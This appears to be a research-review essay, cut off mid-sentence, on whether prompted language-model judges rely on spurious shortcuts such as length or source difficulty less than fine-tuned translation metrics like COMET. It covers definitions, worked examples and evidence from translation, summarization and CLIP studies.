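# Are prompted language-model judges less prone to learned shortcuts than metrics fine-tuned on human assessments?

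## The two kinds of evaluator and what a shortcut is

Automatic evaluators are programs that score the quality of texts such as translations, summaries or chatbot replies. Developers use them because human evaluation is slow and costly. Two kinds are now the most widely used. A fine-tuned metric is a pre-trained language model that developers have trained further on human assessments, meaning quality scores or error annotations that people gave to earlier texts of the same type. A prompted judge is a general language model, such as GPT-4, that receives a written instruction to evaluate a text. Developers do not train its weights on human assessments of that task.

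Human scores correlate with quality, but also with features that merely accompany quality in a particular collection of texts. Length is the standard example. A metric trained to reproduce the scores may learn a shortcut, which means that it relies on such a feature instead of quality. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that a GPT-4 judge is less likely to rely on such features because it was not explicitly fine-tuned on human assessments.

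Whether they are right matters in practice. Automatic metrics are mainly used to rank systems, according to Kocmi and Federmann (2023, *GEMBA-MQM*), for example when a team compares a new model with a baseline or decides whether to put it into production. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers also use evaluators to filter training data and choose among candidate outputs. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys many projects that use a judge's verdicts to help train other models. If an evaluator underrates long texts, it ranks systems incorrectly, and a model trained on its scores learns to write short texts.

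Most direct comparisons of the two kinds of evaluator come from machine translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects human assessments every year and runs both kinds on the same data. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour translation systems that use metrics to pick their outputs, and says that a human ranking will replace it.

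### How people score translations

In direct assessment, the quickest scheme, an annotator compares a translation with its source or with a human-written reference translation and gives it a single score from 0 to 100. Bilingual speakers can do this without special training, but their scores vary a good deal and don't show what was wrong with the translation.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set up a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) for WMT data in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators highlight each error and label its category and severity. A minor error adds 1 penalty point and a major error adds 5, except that a minor punctuation error adds only 0.1 and a passage too garbled to annotate gets 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable system rankings and the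 power to tell systems apart. A passage's final score is the average of its annotators' scores.

MQM penalties add up, so a longer text can lose more points. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Error Span Annotation* with a passage that contains two major errors and scores −10. Repeating the source and the translation lowers the score to −20, although the translation is no worse. Freitag and colleagues had limited this effect by capping the count at five errors per passage.

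Error span annotation, proposed by Kocmi and colleagues, combines the two approaches. Annotators highlight each error and mark it as minor or major, without assigning it a category, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. WMT used it for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that the annotators' slider was labelled "broken" at 0, "flawed" at 33, "good" at 66 and "perfect" at 100.

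### A fine-tuned metric: COMET

COMET is the best-known fine-tuned metric for translation. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) built it on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on text in many languages. Its inputs are the source, the candidate (the translation being evaluated) and a reference.

The underlying pre-trained model, called the backbone, encodes each of these three texts separately and produces a vector of numbers for every word or word fragment. COMET blends the vectors from the model's layers and averages them over the text to get one vector per text: *s* for the source, *h* for the candidate and *r* for the reference. It then multiplies *h* element by element with *s* and with *r*, and takes the absolute differences |*h* − *s*| and |*h* − *r*|. These products and differences highlight where the candidate's vector differs from the other two. COMET joins them with *h* and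 *r* into one long vector, which a small neural network turns into a score.

Training fits the score to the human one. For *N* translations with human scores *H*, the procedure adjusts the weights to minimise the mean squared error of the metric's scores *F*:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(F_i-H_i\right)^2$$

Training updates only the small network during the first pass through the data, then updates the backbone too. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) follows the COMET recipe, which trains the model first on direct assessments and then on MQM scores.

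The formula does not distinguish features that make a translation better from features that only tend to occur in better translations, so training can lower the error by using either kind.

Some fine-tuned metrics, such as COMET's relative CometKiwi, score a translation using only the source and the candidate, without a reference. This task is known as quality estimation. Some fine-tuned metrics are also built on general language models rather than small, specialised ones. Google's MetricX-25, for example, starts from Gemma 3 12B, the kind of model that can also serve as a prompted judge. The two kinds of evaluator are therefore distinguished by training on human assessments, not by size or architecture.

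### A prompted judge: GEMBA

GEMBA was among the first prompted judges for translation. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) modelled a short instruction on direct assessment. The model must give a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means that no meaning survives and 100 means perfect meaning and grammar. The source, the candidate and, in one variant, a reference follow the instruction. The program sends each passage to the model separately and reads the first number in the reply. If the reply contains no valid score, the program raises the randomness of the model's output and tries again, but this happened less than 1% of the time for nearly all models and prompts.

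The resulting scores are coarse. Without a reference translation, GPT-4 gave about 60% of translations a score of exactly 95. COMET outputs a continuous score and rarely gives two different translations the same one.

This version of GEMBA is zero-shot, meaning its prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt includes some. The prompt for GEMBA-MQM, a later version by the same two researchers, contains three passages with their errors annotated and an instruction to list the errors in a new passage the same way, with a category and a severity for each. The program then weights the listed errors to compute a score. The three examples are the same for every language pair. A few-shot judge therefore receives a few annotations in its prompt, but they don't change the model's weights.

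Outside translation, a judge often receives two candidates at once and chooses the better one. Li and colleagues call this pairwise judgment, as opposed to pointwise judgment of a single candidate.

The two kinds may not separate as cleanly as their definitions suggest. Kocmi and Federmann warned that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so any published test data might have been in it. The human scores published with that test data could have been included too. Developers also commonly train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, which are human assessments, though not of translations. "Prompted" describes how the user applies the model, so it does not rule out earlier training on human scores.

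Both kinds remain in use. The 2025 WMT evaluation ran 12 general models as zero-shot judges alongside COMET and other fine-tuned metrics. For the next year's evaluation, WMT (2026) listed xCOMET, a descendant of COMET, as a baseline next to current general models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### Segment level and system level

Researchers test evaluators by measuring how well their scores agree with human assessments, a process called meta-evaluation. At the segment level, the evaluator has to distinguish better from worse translations of individual segments, which are usually sentences and sometimes paragraphs. At the system level, it has to rank whole translation systems correctly, and a system's score is normally the average of its segment scores.

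A common measure at the system level is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the evaluator ranks in the same order as the annotators. Thirteen systems form 78 pairs, so one wrong pair lowers the accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points. At the segment level many studies use Kendall's tau. In its simplest form it takes the number of pairs in the right order (concordant), subtracts the number in the wrong order (discordant) and divides by the total:

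$$\tau=\frac{\text{concordant}-\text{discordant}}{\text{concordant}+\text{discordant}}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and an evaluator that is right as often as wrong gets 0.

An evaluator can do well at the system level and less well at the segment level, or the reverse. With a reference in the prompt, GEMBA on GPT-4 ranked 89.8% of system pairs in the same order as the annotators, against 83.9% for COMET-22, the 2022 version of COMET. On single English–German segments, its tau was 0.36 and COMET-22's was 0.37. Kocmi and Federmann thought the many tied scores might be part of the reason. Lavie and colleagues found a wider split in 2025, using newer measures of ranking accuracy averaged over 14 language pairs. GPT-4.1 reached 0.849 at the system level against COMET-22's 0.709, but COMET-22 led at the segment level by 0.539 to 0.489.

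None of these figures shows what the scores are based on. Two evaluators can have the same tau even if one measures quality and the other measures something that happened to correlate with quality in the test data.

### Spurious correlates and shortcuts

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, give this problem a formal definition. Let *H* be the human score of an output, *F* the metric's score and *S* some feature of the text, such as its length. The definition compares two collections of texts: the evaluation data on which researchers normally test the metric, and a test set that someone has constructed with care. *S* is a spurious correlate if it correlates with *H* in the evaluation data but not in the constructed test set. The metric *F* is spuriously correlated with *S* if two conditions hold:

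1. *F* and *H* correlate highly in the evaluation data but not in the constructed test set.
2. *F* still correlates with *S* in the constructed test set.

Their example is a grammar checker used to score replies in a dialogue. If the evaluation data contain only professionally written replies and ungrammatical nonsense, the grammar checker will agree with human scores almost perfectly. It would fail on a set of fluent replies, only some of which answer the question. Durmus and colleagues similarly treat length as spurious in dialogue because it can be measured without considering what the other speaker said, so a good and a bad reply can be equally long. In their experiments, such simple features often matched or beat the metrics then in use.

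In translation, spurious correlates can arise because some source texts are harder to translate than others. Perrella and colleagues describe a metric that gives a translation a lower score merely for containing many names. If sentences full of names are harder to translate, systems make more mistakes in them, and the metric's low scores will agree with the annotators'. Length can produce the same kind of agreement.

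The following invented data illustrate the effect. Each of the eight translations has a different source, and the longer sources were harder to translate. The "metric" is 100 minus the number of words, regardless of what the words are.

| Translation | Length in words | Human score | Length-only metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 95 | 90 |
| B | 20 | 90 | 80 |
| C | 30 | 80 | 70 |
| D | 40 | 85 | 60 |
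| E | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| F | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| G | 70 | 65 | 30 |
| H | 80 | 50 | 20 |

Eight translations form 28 pairs. The metric orders 26 of them as the annotators did and gets two wrong, C with D and F with G, so its tau is (26 − 2) / 28, or 0.86. Its Pearson correlation with the human scores, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, is 0.96. Most real metrics score lower on both measures.

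The next set balances length: the short and the long translations received the same four human scores.

| Translation | Length in words | Human score | Length-only metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 | 90 | 80 |
| J | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| K | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| L | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| M | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| N | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| O | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| P | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Twelve pairs differ in both length and human score. The metric ranks six correctly and six incorrectly, so its tau with ties left out is 0, as is its Pearson correlation with the human scores. Its scores still follow length perfectly, so both conditions of the definition hold.

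A real evaluator is unlikely to rely on length alone, and partial reliance is harder to detect. Suppose a metric gives half its weight to true quality (here, the human score) and half to the length-only score. In the first table, its Pearson correlation with the annotators is 0.98, higher than that of the length-only score. In the balanced table, this correlation falls to 0.62, and the metric's correlation with length is −0.78. Ordinary evaluation data would not have revealed the problem. Dependence on a shortcut is therefore a matter of degree, and the useful measure is how much agreement with the annotators an evaluator loses once the data are balanced.

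The definition leaves many choices to whoever builds the test set. If a translation is short because it omits half of the source, its length is real evidence of poor quality. Balancing makes sense only if the set contains both good and bad translations at each length, and annotators can see in the text why each is good or bad.

Random error in human scores differs from a shortcut because it follows no feature of the text. Annotators often disagree. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement between MQM annotators of about 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English. Such noise limits the agreement that any evaluator can reach. Having more people score each passage reduces the noise but does not weaken a shortcut.

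Adding annotators does not remove a bias they all share. At WMT in 2020, crowd workers scored nine sets of Chinese–English translations and ranked the one by a human translator last. When Freitag and colleagues had professionals mark the errors, the same human translation came second out of ten. A metric trained on the crowd's scores could reproduce their bias and would look accurate on any test set scored by the same crowd, balanced or not, because the bias is in *H* itself. Exposing it requires better annotators. The growth of MQM penalties with length also comes from *H*. A metric follows the scheme when it lowers its score as errors accumulate over a long passage, but not when it lowers its score for a long passage without errors. Zhang and colleagues traced this second fault in MetricX-24 to a shortage of long, error-free examples in its training data.

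A judge can also have a bias that never helped it agree with human scores, such as a tendency to choose whichever answer comes first in the prompt. If human scores do not follow the order of the answers, this bias lowers agreement from the start and so fails the first condition of Durmus and colleagues. The hypothesis about prompted judges is therefore narrower than a claim about bias in general. A prompted judge could have none of the shortcuts that fine-tuning on human scores produces and still be more biased than a fine-tuned metric.

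## Three views of where shortcuts come from

Three views differ on where an evaluator's shortcuts come from. The score-pool view is that they come from the human scores used to train fine-tuned metrics. The own-shortcuts view is that prompted judges have shortcuts too, which come from their earlier training and their prompts. The coverage view is that an evaluator avoids shortcuts if its training data cover enough varied cases and the model is capable enough, whether or not it was tuned on human scores.

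### The score-pool view

Perrella and colleagues proposed this view for translation, and the judge they had in mind was GEMBA-MQM. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Fine-tuning adjusts a metric's weights until its scores match the human scores in a limited pool of texts.
2. In that pool, features such as length or the difficulty of the source correlate with the scores.
3. Relying on these features lowers the training error, so the metric learns to rely on them.
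4. Nobody adjusted a prompted judge's weights to fit that pool.
5. A model cannot learn the regularities of data it never saw.
6. Therefore a prompted judge relies less on shortcuts than a fine-tuned metric does.

Translation pools are repetitive because many systems translate the same sources. Kocmi and Federmann describe the WMT 2022 MQM data as containing about 106,000 translations in three language pairs, but only about 2,000 source sentences per pair. Each source appears about 18 times, so a metric can learn a lot just by recognising which sources are hard.

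A metric can remove much of its error by learning only which sources are easy to translate. Suppose that two translations of an easy source score 90 and 80, and two translations of a hard source score 60 and 50. A metric that gives all four the average score of 70 has a mean squared error of 250. If it learns only to tell the two sources apart, and gives 85 to both translations of the easy one and 55 to both translations of the hard one, its error falls by 90%, to 25. It still can't tell which translation of either source is better.

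The general form of the argument comes from image classification. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, without training on labelled examples of those classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, argues that such a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit patterns specific to a dataset it never trained on. In the paper's test, training CLIP's classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2% but slightly lowered its average accuracy on other image collections.

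The paper also tested intermediate amounts of training data, from 1 to 128 labelled images per class. CLIP's advantage on the other collections, relative to its ImageNet accuracy, shrank as the training data grew. With 16 images per class, the trained classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse on the other collections. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise found that fine-tuning on ImageNet reduces this robustness, though much of it remains. These comparisons are valuable because they hold the pre-trained model fixed, whereas GPT-4 and COMET differ in size and pre-training as well as in tuning.

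Chat evaluation offers some support too. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four fine-tuned judges on pairs of answers in which the wrong one looked better, for example because it was more fluent or longer. The judges chose the right answer in 17% to 47% of cases, depending on the judge and the test set, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 chose it in 64% to 77%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned judges' good results on familiar test sets may rest on spurious features. But three of the four had learned from verdicts by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 rather than by people, and all four were far smaller than the leading commercial models. The result suggests that narrow tuning can produce shortcuts, but it doesn't show that human scores cause them.

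The argument's conclusion also goes further than its premises, which show at most that a prompted judge did not learn a given shortcut from this pool. The judge may have learned the same shortcut elsewhere. For example, a model could learn from ordinary text that long sentences are generally harder to translate. Even if the judge has none of the metric's shortcuts, it may have just as many others.

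The premise that nobody fitted the judge to human scores is strictly true only of the task's own scores, and only if those scores were not in its training data. A judge's prompt can also contain human assessments, and Li and colleagues cite several projects that include them to teach the judge the standard. The three annotated passages in GEMBA-MQM's prompt are far too few to convey the statistics of 106,000 translations, so the score-pool view can still hold despite this exception. The view is harder to defend when prompts contain hundreds of examples.

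The narrower claim that remains is that a prompted judge lacks the shortcuts peculiar to the pool of human assessments. Whether it is less prone to shortcuts overall depends on the shortcuts it has from other sources.

### The own-shortcuts view

Studies of judges for summaries and chat answers supply most of the premises of this view:

1. A prompted judge's verdict depends on its pre-training, on its later tuning to human preferences and on the wording of its prompt.
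2. Pre-training teaches a model which text is likely, and likely text is not always good text.
3. Preference tuning fits the model to human assessments of chat answers, which have spurious correlates of their own.
4. A prompt can contain cues, such as examples or labels, that influence the verdict but have nothing to do with quality.
5. Therefore a prompted judge can have shortcuts even if it never saw a human score for the task.

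#### Text likelihood

Researchers measure how likely a text is for a model by its perplexity. For a text of *N* words or word fragments *w*, the model gives each one a probability *p* in view of those before it, and

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 6 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among six equally likely words. Familiar, predictable text has a low perplexity.

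Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate machine-written summaries of news articles that experts had already rated. They grouped the summaries by rating and computed each group's average perplexity with an older OpenAI model. The table compares summaries rated low and high for coherence.

| Text measured | Who gave the rating | Average perplexity at rating 2 | Average perplexity at rating 5 |
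|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | GPT-4 | 8.15 | 5.34 |
| Summary | Experts | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Source article | GPT-4 | 8.32 | 6.51 |
| Source article | Experts | 7.67 | 7.63 |

The experts gave slightly higher ratings to predictable summaries, so perplexity carries a little information about quality. GPT-4's ratings correlated with perplexity much more strongly. They even correlated with the perplexity of the source article, which had no bearing on the experts' ratings. Only the summary's perplexity is a plausible shortcut in the sense of Durmus and colleagues. The effect of the source article's perplexity is a bias, because it does not help GPT-4 agree with the experts.

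In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found a similar pattern in pairwise judgments of chat answers. They compared the choices of six open models with people's choices on the same pairs, grouped by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the models favoured the lower-perplexity answer, and four did so more strongly than people. For most models, it made no difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. Wataoka and colleagues note that pre-training lowers a model's perplexity on large text collections and that preference tuning then lowers it on dialogue data. A judge may therefore mark down text only because it is unlike most of the model's training data.

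Later work has found that likelihood explains only part of judges' biases. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. Judges still favoured their own outputs, clearly on programming tasks but barely on health questions. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the judge favoured English over Chinese answers even at equal perplexity. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for the quality of the selected texts and each judge's severity, and concluded that familiarity was not a substantial cause.

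Huang and colleagues offer a related conjecture, that models trained to generate fluent, wordy text also come to prefer it. They trained a judge on DeBERTa, which does not generate text, and it did better than the generative fine-tuned judges on all four sets of misleading pairs. But its lead was only about 2 to 4 percentage points on two of the sets, and it scored below chance on three. GPT-4 also generates text and did far better than any of these judges, so learning to generate text can be only part of the explanation.

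#### Preference tuning

In preference tuning, people compare answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer they chose. The score-pool argument applies to these comparisons too. If people chose the longer answer in most comparisons, the model can learn to write longer answers rather than more helpful ones. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) cites an analysis in which direct preference optimisation, a common preference-tuning method, failed to separate an explanation's length from its quality. Reward models, which score outputs during training, can learn the same bias from preference data.

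A model that has learned to write long answers through preference tuning does not necessarily prefer them as a judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. If preference tuning does leave a length shortcut, its direction must depend on the model and how its developer tuned it.

#### Cues in the prompt

A prompt can introduce a shortcut without any training. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task in which a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking. In every worked example in the prompt, the good bets won and the bad ones lost. Small models missed this pattern and answered roughly at random, while larger models picked it up and consistently gave wrong answers about good bets that lost and bad bets that won.

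Instructions can have a similar effect. An early version of GEMBA-MQM's prompt listed "locale convention" as an error category, meaning the wrong format for things like dates or currencies. The GPT-3.5 judge put 32% of the errors it marked in this category. In one case it flagged "Euros" in a correct translation from Czech, perhaps because Czechs do not pay in euros. When Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, the judge moved about half of these errors to other categories and no longer marked the rest.

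A judge's own earlier output can also act as a cue. Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate coherence and then factual consistency in one reply. The two ratings correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for the human ratings. Authorship labels also affect scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, judges gave their own texts an average of 5.16 when the texts were labeled as their own and 4.60 when they were labeled as another model's.

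#### What follows from these routes

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, give a definition that shows which of these effects count as biases. They write a judge's verdict *J* as a function of the instruction *I*, the candidate answers *R* and the surrounding context *C*:

$$J(I,R,C)=f(Q,Z,C)$$

*Q* stands for how well the answers do the task, and *Z* for irrelevant features such as tone or length. A judge is biased if its verdict changes systematically with *Z* or *C* while *Q* stays fixed. If it merely misjudges *Q* because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, it has made an error. Missing a mistranslated idiom is therefore an error rather than a shortcut, even if a fine-tuned metric catches the mistake.

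Zhou and colleagues tested for 12 biases in 11 judges that write out their verdicts and 7 fine-tuned to output a score. They added an irrelevant feature, such as an invented citation, to answers in pairs that people had already compared. To separate bias from error, they counted only the pairs that each judge had got right before the change. Both groups of judges showed substantial biases.

There is good evidence for the own-shortcuts view that prompted judges have shortcuts, but it does not show that they have as many as fine-tuned metrics or rely on them as heavily. A preference for predictable text could affect both kinds of evaluator, because fine-tuned metrics also start from pre-trained language models. Fine-tuning might weaken that preference or leave it in place.

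### The coverage view

Zhang and colleagues supply the most direct evidence for this view from translation. Its argument is:

1. A model can learn a shortcut from any data in which an irrelevant feature and quality go together.
2. If the data contain enough cases in which the two come apart, relying on the feature raises the training error.
3. A sufficiently able model can then recognise quality itself and has no need of the feature.
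4. All this applies equally to pre-training, preference tuning and fine-tuning on the task.
5. Therefore coverage and ability decide how far an evaluator relies on shortcuts, and fine-tuning on well-chosen data can remove them.

Later work on CLIP favours this explanation over the score-pool view. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) applied CLIP's training method to ImageNet photographs with captions. The resulting models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs, and far less robust than the original CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* also found that zero-shot models pre-trained on this narrow collection were not robust, even though they met the score-pool view's condition for robustness by never training on the task's labels.

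The paper that introduced CLIP had already reported a failure of this kind. Zero-shot CLIP correctly classified only 88% of a standard set of handwritten digits, fewer than a simple statistical classifier working on raw pixels. CLIP's training data contained almost no similar images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that most of CLIP's gains were confined to natural changes in the images, and that it was generally no more robust than standard models on the other tests.

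Fine-tuning has improved some evaluators. Developers sometimes have only a machine-translated reference, which can distort the scores of a metric that compares candidate translations with it. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) compared the metric Prism before and after fine-tuning on human scores, and the fine-tuned version was more reliable with such references. This comparison suits the question because only the tuning differs, but it covers one metric and one weakness.

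Zhang and colleagues reduced MetricX-24's penalty on long passages by retraining it to predict errors relative to length. Larger versions of the metric, trained on the original data, were no less biased, so ability, at least as measured by size, did not make up for poor coverage. The two halves of the coverage view, ability and coverage, can therefore vary separately, as *Inverse Scaling* also shows with its bets.

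Zhou and colleagues trained judges against several biases at once. They generated wrong answers with an attractive but irrelevant feature, so that a judge that relied on the feature would choose wrongly during training. This reduced the biases in both groups of judges and largely preserved their general accuracy. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), however, found that fine-tuning on artificial examples lowered the overall performance of models that answer questions about images, though it helped them with spurious patterns they had not met in training. In text evaluation, Durmus and colleagues (2022) reported promising first results from controlling for spurious correlates.

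These experiments show that fine-tuning can remove shortcuts, but not that it usually does. Developers can only balance the data against a shortcut they already suspect, so commonly used metrics may still contain shortcuts that nobody has looked for.

The view is also hard to refute unless researchers measure coverage in advance, because otherwise they could take any shortcut they find as proof that the data lacked some case. How much coverage is enough also depends on the intended use. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that some researchers call a correlation spurious if it fails on the test data, and others only if it fails under natural changes in the data or in real-world use. A metric trained on news sentences of every length might work on its test data and still fail on legal contracts.

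### Where the views predict different results

Under both the score-pool and coverage views, today's fine-tuned metrics learn shortcuts from narrow data. The remedy is to avoid tuning under the score-pool view and to tune on better data under the coverage view. The own-shortcuts view is compatible with either account of the metrics, but it implies that switching to prompted judges would not eliminate shortcuts. Experiments can distinguish the three views on five points.

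1. **Use of the source text.** A translation can read well and still misrepresent its source. If the score-pool view is right, fine-tuned metrics should often miss this, since they can predict many human scores without comparing the two texts, as sentinel metrics are designed to test. Prompted judges should catch it. On the own-shortcuts view, prompted judges should also give fluent but unfaithful translations too much credit. On the coverage view, either kind should catch the problem if its training included enough translations of this sort.

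2. **Length.** When two translations are equally good but differ in length, the score-pool view implies that fine-tuned metrics will prefer one length and prompted judges will not. The own-shortcuts view allows prompted judges a length preference too, possibly in the opposite direction, because the preference data behind them differ from translation scores. If coverage is what matters, the preference should follow the training data and shrink when developers balance them.

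3. **Unseen domains.** Outside the domains in the pool, fine-tuned metrics should lose more agreement with annotators than prompted judges do, according to the score-pool view. The own-shortcuts view predicts that prompted judges will struggle wherever good text looks unlikely to them, as specialised terminology might. According to the coverage view, both kinds should do worse the further a text lies from their training data, and adding examples from the new domain should repair a fine-tuned metric.

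4. **Optimisation pressure.** Developers can train a translation system to maximise an evaluator's score, which rewards the system for exploiting any shortcut the evaluator has. The score-pool view predicts that scores will rise without a matching gain in quality mainly when the evaluator is a fine-tuned metric. The own-shortcuts view predicts the same for prompted judges, though the system may exploit different features. On the coverage view, a metric should resist better if its training data included outputs from systems optimised in this way.

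5. **Same-backbone comparisons.** Researchers can prompt a model to judge and fine-tune a copy of it on human scores. The score-pool view predicts that the tuned copy will rely more on shortcuts than the original. The own-shortcuts view predicts shortcuts in the original as well, which the copy may keep, lose or exchange for others. On the coverage view, tuning on a narrow pool should add shortcuts and tuning on a balanced one should remove them. This test bears most directly on the question because the two evaluators share their size and pre-training.

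## Do the scores depend on the right information?

To illustrate the scoring task at WMT25, Lavie and colleagues give the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" with the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" and a score of 25%. The translation is fluent English, so a reader can tell that "I" should be "we" and "Spanish" should be "Italian" only by comparing it with the source.

A partial-input test checks whether an evaluator can agree with annotators without comparing the texts it is given, such as a translation and its source. Researchers train a metric that sees only part of the material, such as the translation alone, and test it on the usual evaluation data. If it does nearly as well as a metric that sees everything, high agreement on those data does not prove that the full metric compares the texts. The test shows how much agreement the visible part alone can produce, but not how much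 of a particular evaluator's agreement comes from that part.

A metric that never sees the source can still find real fluency errors, but it takes a shortcut when it infers from fluent wording that the meaning is right too. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) sorts translation errors by what a reader needs in order to find them. Mistranslations, omissions and additions require both the source and the translation. Errors of spelling, grammar, word order or register are visible in the translation alone, and so is a name that changes halfway through a document. The paper's evaluator, FACET, prompts GPT-4.1 mini once for each of three groups of errors (accuracy, fluency and consistency) and shows it the source only for accuracy.

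### Copied text in summaries

Before prompted judges were common, Durmus and colleagues studied a similar problem in metrics that measure the faithfulness of news summaries. A summary is faithful if it contains only claims that its article supports. One of these metrics, FactCC, is a classifier trained on artificial examples that its developers made by altering sentences from articles. Another, DAE, checks whether the article supports each grammatical relation in the summary.

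The suspected shortcut was density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. Copying usually keeps a summary faithful, so density tracks human scores. But density can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies equally long passages. Durmus and colleagues compared the metrics with density, using existing human scores for the output of 16 summarization systems.

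| Metric | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with density | Accuracy on all system pairs | Accuracy on abstractive, faithful systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | similar to DAE | – | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 | 80.4% | 37.9% |

A faithfulness metric should correlate somewhat with density, because both correlate with the human scores. If that were the only link between DAE and density, their correlation would be roughly 0.38 × 0.38, or 0.14, but it was 0.76.

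The last column covers systems that write in their own words and still average more than 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness. They all copy little, so density no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Both metrics and density itself fell below the 50% expected from guessing. These were also the best systems of the time, and so the ones developers most needed to compare.

Durmus and colleagues then trained a metric that could not easily use density. They added a second component, trained to predict density from the model's internal representation of the text, and adjusted the model to make this prediction fail. The resulting metric's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with density. It ranked 85.3% of all system pairs correctly, and 59.2% of the pairs among the abstractive, faithful systems. The same pre-trained model, trained on the same examples without the extra component, ranked only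 77.9% and 27.7% correctly. The two metrics differed only in their access to density, so the comparison is good evidence that density had caused many of the ranking errors.

FactCC was trained on artificial examples, not human assessments, but still relied on copied text. A dialogue metric with similar training, MNLI+Adv, showed the same pattern when Durmus and colleagues tested whether replies were grounded in a given document. Its scores correlated at 0.37 with human judgments and at 0.51 with density. This matters for the score-pool view because it means human scores are not the only source of shortcuts, as the coverage view would predict. None of the evaluators was a prompted judge, so these results do not show whether prompted judges are less prone to shortcuts.

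### Metrics that cannot see the source

Perrella and colleagues brought partial-input tests to the WMT evaluation. They call their restricted metrics sentinel metrics, because an unexpectedly high rank for one of them indicates a problem with the evaluation. One metric receives only the source, one only the candidate and one only the reference. They trained these metrics on direct assessments and MQM scores from WMT 2017 to 2022. The sentinels in the 2025 evaluation started from XLM-RoBERTa, the backbone of COMET, so they show what a metric of COMET's general type can learn from only part of the input.

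Perrella and colleagues concluded that WMT's way of ranking metrics favoured both metrics trained to imitate human assessments and metrics with continuous scores.

The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a source the same score, so it cannot tell a good translation from a bad one, but it can learn which sources are hard to translate. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) shows how much this helps on the English–German data from WMT24. The table lists evaluators that work without a reference. GEMBA-ESA is a prompted judge, and XCOMET-QE, MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE and CometKiwi are fine-tuned metrics.

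| Evaluator | Pearson, all translations pooled | Accuracy within each source | Pairwise difference Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-QE | 0.428 | 0.520 | 0.397 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE | 0.336 | 0.526 | 0.349 |
| GEMBA-ESA | 0.282 | 0.507 | 0.319 |
| CometKiwi | 0.229 | 0.467 | 0.288 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.306 | 0.517 | 0.223 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.262 | 0.429 | 0.000 |

In the first column, the source-only sentinel beats CometKiwi, which reads both the source and the translation, and the candidate-only sentinel beats the prompted judge. Pooling translations of different sources rewards an evaluator for recognising difficult sources.

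Comparing only translations of the same source removes that reward. The second column does this with the accuracy measure that WMT used in 2024 and 2025. It gives credit for each pair in the right order and for each pair that both the annotators and the evaluator tied:

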